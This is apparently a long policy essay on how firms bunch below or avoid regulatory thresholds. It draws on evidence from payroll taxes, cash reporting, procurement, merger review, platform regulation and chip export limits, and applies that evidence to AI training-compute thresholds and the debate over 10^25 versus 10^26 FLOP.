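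Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each year 2% of small firms become large (*q*) and 8% of large firms become small (*h*). Without a threshold, 200 firms are large, and each year 16 firms grow and 16 shrink. If a threshold deters 18% of the firms that would have grown, about 13 firms move up in the first year instead of 16, leaving three fewer large firms. Large firms keep shrinking at the old rate, and each year the threshold deters some of the firms that would have replaced them, so the number of large firms eventually settles at 170. The final shortage of 30 firms is about ten times the first year's, and it takes about seven years to reach half that size.

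The calculation also works backwards. If *L* is the share of firms that are large while the threshold is in force, the share without it would be *L* / (1 − *p*(1 − *L*)). The numbers above give 0.17 / (1 − 0.18 × 0.83), or 20%, as expected. A researcher who knows *p* can therefore reconstruct the distribution without the threshold, even while the threshold still exists.

In the full model, firms have a continuous range of sizes and grow or shrink partly by chance. The threshold slows growth only in a narrow band just below it, but it reduces the number of firms by the same proportion at every size above it, because a firm must pass the threshold to reach any larger size. If 18% of the firms that would have passed the threshold do not, about 18% will be missing at every larger size. This assumes that firms grow in small steps. A firm that starts large, or jumps from far below the threshold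 to far above it, skips the band where growth is slow.

To estimate *p*, the Finnish study compared firms with depreciation between about €27,700 and the threshold to firms with depreciation between about €15,200 and €27,700 in the years before the repeal. The smaller firms were too far below the threshold to worry about it, so their growth indicated how the larger ones would have grown without it. An unusual number of the larger firms grew to just below the threshold. About 18% of those that would otherwise have crossed it did not. With comparison groups of still smaller firms, the estimate was 20% or 26%.

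Jysmä and colleagues then used this 18% and data from only 2005 to 2007 to predict the distribution without the threshold. The prediction closely matched the actual distribution in 2011 to 2013. It implied that the threshold had reduced the number of firms above it by 18%, and the shortage extended to firms whose depreciation was more than eight times the threshold. The missing firms returned gradually over several years.

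Among firms at about a third to three times the threshold, the actual counts after the repeal imply a shortage of about 13%, while the model predicts about 17%. The gap may reflect firms that were still adjusting. Closures above the threshold became rarer after the repeal, so the tax may also have forced some firms there to close. If so, deterred growth would explain only part of the shortage. Avoidance on paper seems to explain little of the shortage, because depreciation in company accounts showed the same pattern, and outside auditors check those accounts for about 90% of the firms.

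### Why studies near the threshold miss the effect

A standard bunching study estimates what the size distribution would be without the threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the sizes on either side of the cluster, treating firms well above the threshold as unaffected. If the threshold has reduced the number of firms at every larger size by the same proportion, the curve will be too low there, and the estimate will include only the firms clustered next to the threshold. The calculation in the previous section also misses this kind of effect, because it takes the developer's preferred size as given and leaves out how staying small this year changes the next run.

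Comparing firms before and after a repeal is also difficult because the repeal changes which firms are above the threshold. Suppose 100 firms would be above the threshold if it did not exist, and it keeps 13 of them below. When the government abolishes it, those 13 cross. They are smaller than the firms already above, so they lower that group's average just when the repeal should be raising it. A simple comparison of the two sides then shows almost no change. In Finland, such a comparison estimated that labour costs rose by 0.4% and employment by about 1%, while capital fell by nearly 5%.

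The Finnish study corrects for this by adding the share of firms that crossed, multiplied by the original gap in size between the two groups. For labour costs, the share was about 13%, and firms above the threshold spent about three times as much as firms below it. After the correction, the threshold lowered labour costs by roughly 14%, employment by 12%, capital by 10% and value added by 13%. The paper summarises these results as affected firms being about 10% smaller. The affected firms include those that stayed below the threshold because of it, and most of the 10% reflects their absence from the larger group, so the figure does not mean that every firm above the threshold shrank by a tenth.

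Almost all of the measured effect therefore comes from the correction, which assumes that the firms held back looked, on average, like ordinary firms below the threshold. Nobody can test this directly. If most of the firms held back were close to the threshold, they were already larger than ordinary firms below it, and the true effect is smaller. The estimates for capital, revenue and value added also tend to rise when the comparison includes firms further from the threshold, which widens the gap that the correction multiplies. The shortage of larger firms is better established than the 10% estimate, since it shows up in simple counts.

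Benzarti and Harju, two of the three authors, had studied the same tax before. Their 2021 paper, *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production*, used responses near the threshold and found that a higher payroll tax reduced firms' output only slightly. The later estimate for value added is about 13%. That is a large difference for one tax in one country, and part of it depends on the assumption about the firms held back.

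The growth barrier could also explain part of the French result. The 2.3% estimate relies on the claim that a fixed cost cannot reduce the number of firms far above 50 employees. In the Finnish model it can, because each firm deterred at the threshold is also missing from the larger sizes. Some of the apparent tax on every worker may therefore be the accumulated effect of a fixed cost. Under-reporting would also produce part of the drop seen in tax returns, and the French data cannot cleanly separate the three explanations.

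### What predicts strong bunching

Nobody has tested thresholds that differ in only one respect, so the findings below come from comparing cases. Four features of a threshold seem to matter most.

*The cost starts all at once.* French firms also take on new obligations at 10 employees, such as paying social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly. Garicano and colleagues estimated that these cost firms close to nothing in most industries, and the break in firm sizes at 10 is much fainter than at 50. English solar farms above 50 MW faced hundreds of thousands of pounds in extra costs and years of delay, and developers built almost none in that range. Economists have also found that firms respond to value-added tax thresholds in Finland and Japan.

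*The firm can control its measured size precisely.* A solar developer can choose 49.9 MW, and a French employer can report 49 employees. The employer's actual workforce is harder to control, because people resign and change their hours, and the legal count is hard to calculate. In one dispute, two auditors put a company's workforce in November 2004 at 50.31 and 49.98, and France's highest civil court did not settle the case until 2017. Firms that cannot hit an exact size leave a margin below the threshold, so any avoidance spreads over a wide range of sizes and is harder to see. Training compute falls between these two cases, because a developer can plan a run closely but cannot know its exact total in advance.

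*The threshold stays fixed for years.* The Finnish threshold lasted for 36 years, and from 1988 it was not raised even for inflation. Firms had time to learn where it was, and the lost growth accumulated. A new threshold may look harmless because few firms have yet had to decide whether to cross it. The European compute threshold has applied only since August 2025, so a small cluster just below it today would be weak evidence about its long-run effect.

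*Firms grow slowly.* In the example of the previous section, a developer with $2 million of compliance costs would shrink if its preferred run was up to 1.3 times the threshold. A firm growing by 3% a year would take about nine years to pass through that range, and each year it could avoid the cost by staying a little smaller. A firm that doubles every year would pass through in under five months. But fast-growing firms can still be tempted to under-report. The French firms that Askenazy and colleagues caught falsely declaring fewer than 50 employees had been growing much faster than the firms that declared honestly, and afterwards they grew just as fast.

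## Evidence of splitting and under-reporting around reporting thresholds

The French employers who declared 49 workers while paying 51 did not shrink. Bank customers, public buyers, merging companies and online platforms have responded similarly to other thresholds, by splitting an activity or describing it differently while continuing it. How far they go depends mostly on who determines the number the regulator sees and how hard that number is to change.

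### Cash deposits under $10,000

Under a 1970 law, US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. Customers decide how much cash to bring in on a given day, so splitting a deposit takes little effort. Someone with $18,000 can deposit $9,000 on each of two trips. By the mid-1980s criminals were routinely dividing large sums this way, and in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime, according to Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer's *Searching for Smurfs* (2025).

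The offence, known as *structuring*, appears in the U.S. Code under *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. A person commits it by splitting a transaction, or helping someone else to, "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year. The offence covers legally earned cash, such as a shopkeeper's takings.

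The definition of structuring covers any number of transactions, at any number of banks, on any number of days. But a deposit just under the threshold does not prove structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. It says bank staff should check the account's history and what they know about the customer before concluding that this is structuring. Stronger clues include money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting.

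Banks file a separate report with the government when they suspect a crime, and structuring is still among the crimes they report most often. So the 1986 law did not stop structuring, although nobody knows how much more common it would be without the law.

The Treasury can also lower the threshold in a particular area to prevent evasion. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Splitting $18,000 into transactions below $1,000 would take at least 19 transactions, instead of the two needed to stay below $10,000. The order makes splitting harder, but it also produces many more reports on law-abiding customers.

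At the national level, the pressure is to raise the threshold. Congress has not changed it in more than fifty years, and banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The committee also cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, that law enforcement had looked at only 5.4% of such reports. That figure does not reflect the money that launderers kept out of banks because of the reports. A Senate bill would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds*. The Treasury is also considering an increase and may take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

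### Do launderers know the secret thresholds?

Banks also review transactions above their own secret thresholds, which in the United States are generally below $10,000. Customers can't aim just below these thresholds unless a bank employee leaks them. Jensen and colleagues tested for leaks at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, using the logic of a bunching study.

They took two types of transaction from 2019, one with about 50,000 records and the other with about 250,000, and sorted each by size on a logarithmic scale. They then fitted the usual smooth curve to the sizes away from the bank's alert threshold. A surplus of transactions just below the threshold and a shortage just above it would suggest that customers were "smurfing", or splitting large sums into small ones.

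The estimates showed no sign of smurfing, the splitting of transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. Four of the five estimates at the real thresholds were negative, and the fifth, 0.12% of transactions, was too close to zero to count as evidence. In simulations, the method always detected smurfing that affected 0.5% of transactions. When smurfing affected 0.1%, the method detected it in two of three versions with the larger dataset and in none with the smaller one.

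The test on real transactions was probably less sensitive than the simulations imply, because the simulated sizes followed a smooth textbook distribution exactly, while the real ones fit it closely but not perfectly. One estimate for the smaller dataset was −3.2%, although a good fit with no smurfing should give roughly zero. In the matching simulation, smurfing of 0.5% of transactions raised the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the same amount at Spar Nord could have gone unnoticed.

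The bank later stopped using one of the thresholds, which allowed a second test. Jensen and colleagues compared transaction sizes in the month before the change with those in the same month a year later and found no significant difference. But with roughly 4,000 transactions a month, the test could detect only differences of about 3 percentage points or more between the two distributions. Neither test could detect a launderer who stayed far below the threshold or spread the money over several banks. The null result is therefore evidence against a widespread leak at Spar Nord, but it cannot rule out a few well-informed customers.

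### Contract values in Colombia

In public procurement, the buyer often chooses the figure that determines which rules apply. In Colombia, for example, a public body estimates a contract's value before inviting bids. If the estimate doesn't exceed the body's small-purchase threshold, it can use a quick procedure with a five-day invitation, no guarantees and an award to the lowest price. For the bodies with the smallest budgets, the threshold in 2024 was 36.4 million pesos, or roughly $9,000.

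*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) examined the complete public records and found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase threshold than a smooth distribution would predict. The excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the threshold.

The cluster in the Colombian data moved with the thresholds, which would not happen if it came only from officials budgeting in whole millions of pesos. The law sets each body's threshold as a multiple of the minimum wage, with five bands that depend on the body's annual budget. The thresholds therefore change every January and differ between bodies, while round numbers stay the same. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tested the previous year's threshold, they found no excess there. For the two lowest bands, they also estimated the distribution expected without a threshold, using bodies with larger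 budgets that bought at the same peso values in the same year but had no threshold nearby. This gave an excess of 41,165 purchases, compared with 34,223 when they fitted a curve to the same two bands.

Of the 49,631 excess purchases, 12,561 had an estimated value exactly equal to the threshold. These qualified for the quick procedure, which covers any contract that does not *exceed* the threshold. Some officials may have entered the maximum innocently, because they wanted as much as the quick procedure allows. Small clusters at exactly the threshold also appear in types of contract to which the threshold doesn't apply, perhaps because officials use it as a convenient budget figure. Excluding the exact values still leaves an excess of 37,070 purchases. An honest estimate of 99% of the threshold is lawful too, and we cannot tell from the count which estimates are dishonest.

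Splitting seems to explain little of the excess. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño checked whether each small purchase had a "sibling", another purchase by the same body in the same product family within 45 days. Purchases just below the threshold were no more likely to have a sibling than those far below it, but they were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one awarded to the same supplier, on a base of 2%. The test would miss purchases split more than 45 days apart or across product families.

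Trimming slightly larger purchases explains more of the excess below the threshold, but not all of it. Each trimmed purchase should leave one missing above the threshold. The number missing between the threshold and 1.5 times its value was only 31% of the excess. Some of the rest probably shifted from other procedures. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which a public body picks a supplier without competition, for four months before a presidential election, and small purchases rose by 18% during the bans.

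A low estimate restricts the buyer little because the law allows a contract to grow by up to 50% after the award. This matters most at the higher threshold, above which a body must hold a full open tender. The excess just below that threshold was 3,157 purchases, and 46% of them ended up above it. They attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7 for contracts just above the threshold. A rule that depends only on the size declared at the start allows the same under-reporting, whether it applies to a contract or to a planned training run.

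Raising the threshold each year with the minimum wage did not reduce the clustering, because buyers kept track of the changes. In Chile, the cluster at one procurement threshold disappeared after the government abolished the threshold in 2024, but the stricter procedure that had applied above it also ended.

### Company purchases below the notification limit

In the United States, companies that plan to merge must notify the antitrust agencies and wait up to 30 days if the deal is large enough. The threshold is now $134 million. The buyer values the deal, but must follow common valuation practice.

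Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification threshold. Their 2021 summary of the work, published under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes checks much like the Colombian ones. The cluster moved with the threshold each year, and it was absent among hotel and real estate deals, which never require notification.

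The deals in the cluster more often included an *earnout*, a payment that depends on how the acquired business performs later. An earnout's value is not known in advance, so the buyer has more freedom in valuing the deal. Sellers accepted lower prices but more often received cash, a job for their chief executive after the sale, or better liability insurance for their directors. Buyers therefore compensated sellers for avoiding notification partly in forms that did not count towards the deal's value.

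Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, found no bunching below the notification threshold among acquisitions of listed companies. These firms had the same reason to avoid notification but much less control over the deal value, because the target's market price is public and its shareholders vote on the offer. Still, companies that merged just below the threshold later cut research spending and patenting more than those that merged just above it, so the lack of review seems to have changed how firms behaved even without manipulation.

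Firms can also respond by attempting deals they would not have risked under review. In 2001 Congress raised the merger notification threshold from about $10 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and that mergers between competitors rose sharply. Over the next ten years, the change brought more than $50 billion of US output into such mergers, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

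*New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019), a post on the antitrust blog Truth on the Market, objects that lower regulatory costs could also have caused the rise in newly exempt mergers between competitors. But newly exempt mergers between companies that did not compete avoided the same paperwork, and they did not rise in the same way. Wollmann's explanation, that competitors had feared review, fits this difference better. The post's objection that the increase alone does not prove harm to customers is stronger.

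Later work on kidney dialysis clinics found such harm. Clinics are small and compete locally, so a cheap purchase can remove a patient's only alternative. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* finds that patient survival fell by about 2 percentage points, from 86%, in clinics whose owners made exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition. He estimates that notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the agencies $10 million, excluding the companies' own costs.

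Avoidance can also be missing from the data that researchers use to look for it. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* shows that about 60% of US mergers between 1994 and 2011 had no published price, and that the number of these mergers rose by nearly 50% relative to the others after the 2001 change. Listed companies must report the total cash they spend on acquisitions each year, so he could recover some of the missing prices from their accounts, for example when a company made only one purchase in a year. Most of the hidden deals were worth between $10 million and $100 million, so the old rule would have covered them. As with the French payroll records, the evidence came from a document that firms had to file for another purpose.

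Some deals do not have to be reported because accounting rules leave most patents, software and customer data off the balance sheet. For a company with few assets on its balance sheet, the reporting threshold can be much higher than $134 million. Counting these assets would add about 263 notified deals a year, according to a paper summarised by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024).

The agencies add a buyer's earlier stakes in a company to the new purchase, so buying the company in two steps does not help avoid review. This practice does not catch a buyer that acquires a series of different small companies. *Serial acquisitions* examines a rule that would trigger review once the combined value of a buyer's successive purchases passed a limit. In most cases the review would happen at the same time as now or moderately earlier, but in long series it could happen several years earlier. For the largest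 technology companies, the rule would mainly cover small deals and those with incomplete valuations.

### User counts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, to online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Each platform counts its own users and has to publish the figure at least every six months. In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram declared 41 million EU users. In August 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the European Commission was investigating whether the figure was too low.

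A platform can declare a lower number of users without hiding any. The German fashion retailer Zalando had more than 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million counted. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and the Act's platform rules concern only the outside sellers. The 30 million was Zalando's estimate of the users attributable to those sellers. The calculation took little effort and, if accepted, would have spared Zalando the strictest duties.

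The Commission applied them anyway, since the Act allows it to use information other than the declared figure. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the decision. It held that the Commission could count all of Zalando's users because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the outside sellers' offers. Under this approach, uncertainty works against a platform that cannot separate its users, whereas in the English solar cases an unclear definition of capacity helped developers stay below the threshold.

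### Lawful planning and evasion

Staying below a threshold is generally lawful if the activity really is that size and the declared number is honest. A company may buy a smaller rival to avoid the review that a larger purchase would trigger, and a town hall may spend exactly the permitted maximum. Zalando left its calculation open to inspection and defended it in court, rather than concealing users.

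The structuring law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report, so identical deposits can be legal or illegal depending on the customer's purpose. This protects a café owner whose takings happen to come to $9,900, but it also means prosecutors have to prove intent. A cluster of deposits just below a threshold can show that many people are avoiding it without showing that any particular person is.

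Adding the parts together requires no proof of intent, so it can also catch people who divided an activity for ordinary reasons. It works only if someone can see all the parts. The merger agencies can ask a buyer what it already owns, but a bank does not normally see a customer's deposits at other banks, and a cloud provider does not normally see the computing a customer rents elsewhere.

US merger rules add up a buyer's stakes and also require the agencies to disregard any device that the parties adopted to avoid notification, applying the threshold to the substance of the deal. This makes a sham division risky, but cases such as earnouts are harder to judge. An earnout can be a normal way to share risk between buyer and seller, and its value depends on a forecast that the agencies would have trouble proving dishonest.

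## Whether AI developers would shrink or split training runs

Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of bunching in training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) comes closest. It forecasts how many models will exceed each compute threshold and warns that the forecast would be too high if the rules made companies less willing to release models above a threshold, which it says could happen. It doesn't estimate by how much. The earlier formula gives the range of run sizes that developers would shrink, and the paper's counts suggest how many models fall in that range.

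### How many models are near each threshold

By the earlier formula, only developers whose preferred run is slightly above a threshold have a reason to shrink it. A developer that wants a run of 10^27 FLOP would lose about $2 billion by stopping at the American threshold of 10^26.

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range: 103 to 306) and about 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). These totals include models far above each threshold, so the number just above it depends on how model sizes are distributed.

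Kumar and Manning found that from 2017 to 2023, developers used roughly ten times as much compute in total on models ten times the size. Since each larger model also used ten times as much, every tenfold band of sizes contained about the same number of models. This supports the earlier example's assumption that model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Kumar and Manning also forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

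The numbers below use the earlier formula and chip prices and assume that each tenfold band gains 15 models a year. The $20 million case includes the cost of a nine-week delay on top of $2 million in other compliance costs.

| Compliance cost | Threshold | Developers shrink runs of up to | Models shrunk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10^25 | 1.58 times the threshold | About 3 |
| $2 million | 10^26 | 1.17 times the threshold | About 1 |
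| $20 million | 10^25 | 3.1 times the threshold | About 7 |
| $20 million | 10^26 | 1.58 times the threshold | About 3 |

These numbers could be too high, since they include models that developers would offer only in countries without the rule, such as China. They could also be too low at the European threshold, because the forecast relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. When Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. As the largest runs grow, models near 10^25 FLOP will become less prominent, and the database will miss more of them. The developers of these models are also the most likely to shrink a run to stay below the threshold.

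Rapid growth in compute shortens the time a developer spends near a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. A developer growing at that rate would pass from 10^25 to 1.58 × 10^25 in under four months. Since developers train only a few large models a year, many would skip that range. In Finland, firms held back at a threshold were also missing from every larger size, but this growth barrier depended on firms growing in small steps. It should matter less for developers whose runs grow this fast, though it could still affect those that grow slowly.

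### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep training compute secret, so most counts rely on outside estimates. Anthropic provided a partial check on those estimates on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. McCandlish later clarified that the operation counts include reinforcement learning, as the forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*.

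Models at the frontier can fall below the American threshold, but that doesn't mean Anthropic shrank them to get there. Runs sized to avoid the threshold would fall just below 10^26, whereas Anthropic's post said that many had used "considerably less". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Kaplan attributed the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning that better training methods get more capability from each operation.

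Anthropic has also proposed a lower threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. A company trying to avoid regulation by staying below 10^26 would be unlikely to propose a threshold that covers those models. The proposal may still serve Anthropic's interests, because it already evaluates its models and publishes the results, so new duties might burden it less than a rival.

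Keeping a model below 10^26 might not have spared Anthropic much anyway, because California's law applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceed 10^26. If so, the company is a frontier developer in California whatever the size of its other models, although some duties still depend on the model.

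### Why staying below may cost less than it seemed

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a developer could stay below a threshold more cheaply than regulators had assumed. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer that wanted a run of that size would lose about $180 million by stopping at the 10^26 threshold, so it would rather pay almost any likely compliance cost. Nesov now thinks that several of those models were below 10^26. A developer that wanted runs of that size would lose nothing by staying below the threshold, and one that wanted 1.3 × 10^26 operations would lose only about $6 million by shrinking its run.

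Better algorithms do not always reduce the loss from shrinking a run. Suppose a new method makes each operation three times as productive for every developer. Under the earlier formula, each doubling of compute still adds the same value, so developers want runs of the same size as before and lose the same amount by shrinking them. The loss is smaller for a developer that can make up for a smaller run with better data or algorithms. In the earlier example, the largest run that a developer would shrink was 1.30 times the threshold, and this flexibility could raise it to 1.66 times.

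Reinforcement learning gives developers some of this choice. Kaplan compared three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that had performed almost identically in pre-training. Radar Digital reported that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own safety risks. The European and American thresholds count computation from both stages, so a better algorithm that reduces the total helps a developer stay below them, but shifting computation from one stage to the other doesn't.

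Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using the newer methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

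The disclosure also makes existing counts less reliable. If outsiders overestimated Claude's compute, some models they placed above 10^26 were below it. A developer would shrink a run to avoid a $2 million cost only if the run would otherwise use between 10^26 and 1.17 × 10^26. An estimate wrong by a factor of three cannot show whether a model was in that range.

### The dispute over 10^25

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) set out what it wanted US law to require. The duties would apply to a developer whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train and which also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a developer would have to

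- publish a safety framework and certify each year that it had followed it;
- publish a risk report at least every six months;
- hire an independent evaluator;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill based on these proposals. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model's release if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

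David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the threshold. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover developers of much less capable systems, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

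Sacks is right that a fixed cost weighs more on a small developer. At the earlier rental prices, a $2 million compliance cost would add about 14% to the cost of a run at 10^25, but only about 0.14% at 10^27. If 10^25 were the only criterion, a start-up planning a run slightly above it would have good reason to shrink the run.

But the June framework also has a financial test. A start-up that earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research would have no obligations under it, however large its training run. Every company the framework covers earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on research, so a cost of $2 million would be less than 0.4% of its AI revenue or less than 0.2% of its research spending. A company spokesperson said the leaked bill represented the framework. If the bill keeps the financial test, Sacks's objection is wrong about today's start-ups.

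His word "eventually" has more support. Computing is getting cheaper, and Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^25 to rise more than fivefold between April 2025 and the end of 2028. The framework's financial limits would rise only with inflation, unless the agency that reviews the criteria each year changed them. A successful start-up would therefore meet both tests in time. Still, most companies in Silicon Valley neither train models of this size nor earn $500 million from AI.

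The comparison with 10^27 also looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure, which came four days after Sacks's second statement. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold at 10^26 would exclude these models, and one at 10^27 would exclude most of the industry.

The financial test may also change how companies avoid the duties, because a company that has already passed 10^25 could stay exempt by keeping its AI revenue below $500 million. Few would turn away customers to save a few million dollars, but a company that also sells other services has some choice in how much of its revenue it counts as AI revenue. Zalando made a similar argument when it counted only some of its visitors as platform users.

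### Chips designed to fit export limits

The closest precedent in the AI industry involves chips. On 7 October 2022 BIS, the US export-control agency, announced that sellers would need a licence to ship chips to China if the chips reached both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the second limit. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it made a similar change to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

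Nvidia had reduced the one feature that brought its chips under the rule but kept the computing speed that the rule was meant to deny, so buyers lost fairly little. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the resulting H800 chips.

BIS responded about a year later, on 17 October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange and set new limits on performance relative to the chip's area and on total processing performance, which its 2026 rule on remote access also uses. The new limits covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400.

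Nvidia cut the H20's performance much more than that of its predecessors. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but it kept very fast memory, which made it useful for answering users' requests. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence as well, this time because of its memory and data-exchange speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences after all.

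Nvidia needed about a month to offer a chip that fitted the first set of limits, while BIS needed a year to revise them. Developers might respond as quickly to a compute threshold if they could change the measured number without losing much. However, Nvidia had more to gain, because a licence requirement threatened most of its data-centre sales in China, then worth billions of dollars a year, whereas the duties on a model above 10^25 operations might cost a few million. A training total is also harder to trim than a chip's specification, because it counts every operation, whereas Nvidia could reduce data exchange and keep the rest of its chip's performance.

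### Splitting a run and spreading cloud use

Dividing the training of one model among distant data centres doesn't lower its training compute, because an operation counts towards the threshold wherever it is performed. Dividing the work might make the total easier to hide, since no single provider would see the whole run, but a developer that hid the total would be under-reporting.

Hiding a training run by splitting it across distant sites is expensive. The chips must exchange results constantly, because each needs the others' results before it can continue. Fast connections keep the wait short inside a data centre, but connections between distant sites are slower, and idle chips still cost money. Training at 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,200 H100s for three months, assuming that each achieves 40% of its top speed, and training at 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000. Few customers rent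 that many connected chips for that long, so a provider would probably notice.

To avoid the duties openly, a developer would have to show that parts of the training belonged to separate models, each below the threshold. Separate smaller models are usually worth less than one large model, and the legal definitions close off much of what remains:

- California adds the developer's later material modifications to the total for the original run.
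- The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model.
- The House draft of the Great American AI Act covers a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and adds its affiliates' revenue to its own, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A developer could not escape the revenue test by moving its training into a subsidiary.

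Training compute is harder to add up when unrelated companies do the work. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This keeps small firms that adapt a model from taking on all of its developer's duties, but it also leaves no single company responsible for the combined total. Kumar and Manning left modified models out of their forecast and warn that this could make it too low.

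Spreading a cloud customer's total use across providers is much easier, because most of that use does not have to happen in one place. In inference, one machine or a small group of machines can answer a user's request without waiting for those handling other requests. A company can therefore send half its requests to one provider and half to another without making the answers worse.

If a customer tier brought duties costing $2 million a year, and each extra provider cost $200,000 in contracts and engineering, a customer could add up to ten providers before complying became cheaper. Each provider would see a customer below the tier. Many companies already use several providers to get better prices or guard against failures, so a regulator could not treat that alone as a sign of avoidance.

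A threshold on total cloud use would mostly miss the customers that want to avoid it, unless someone adds up their use across providers. A provider could still identify large training runs from its own records, since those runs need thousands of connected chips at one site. A tier based on how many connected chips a customer reserves would therefore be harder to avoid than one based on total monthly use. But the regulator would learn little about inference from such a tier.

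### The case for and against measuring compute

Critics argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger even if nobody tries to avoid the threshold. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, gave two reasons in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold soon stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Some gains also come from computation that a model does after training, before it answers, which a threshold on training compute does not count. Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence for her first reason, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would fall below the threshold in every American law.

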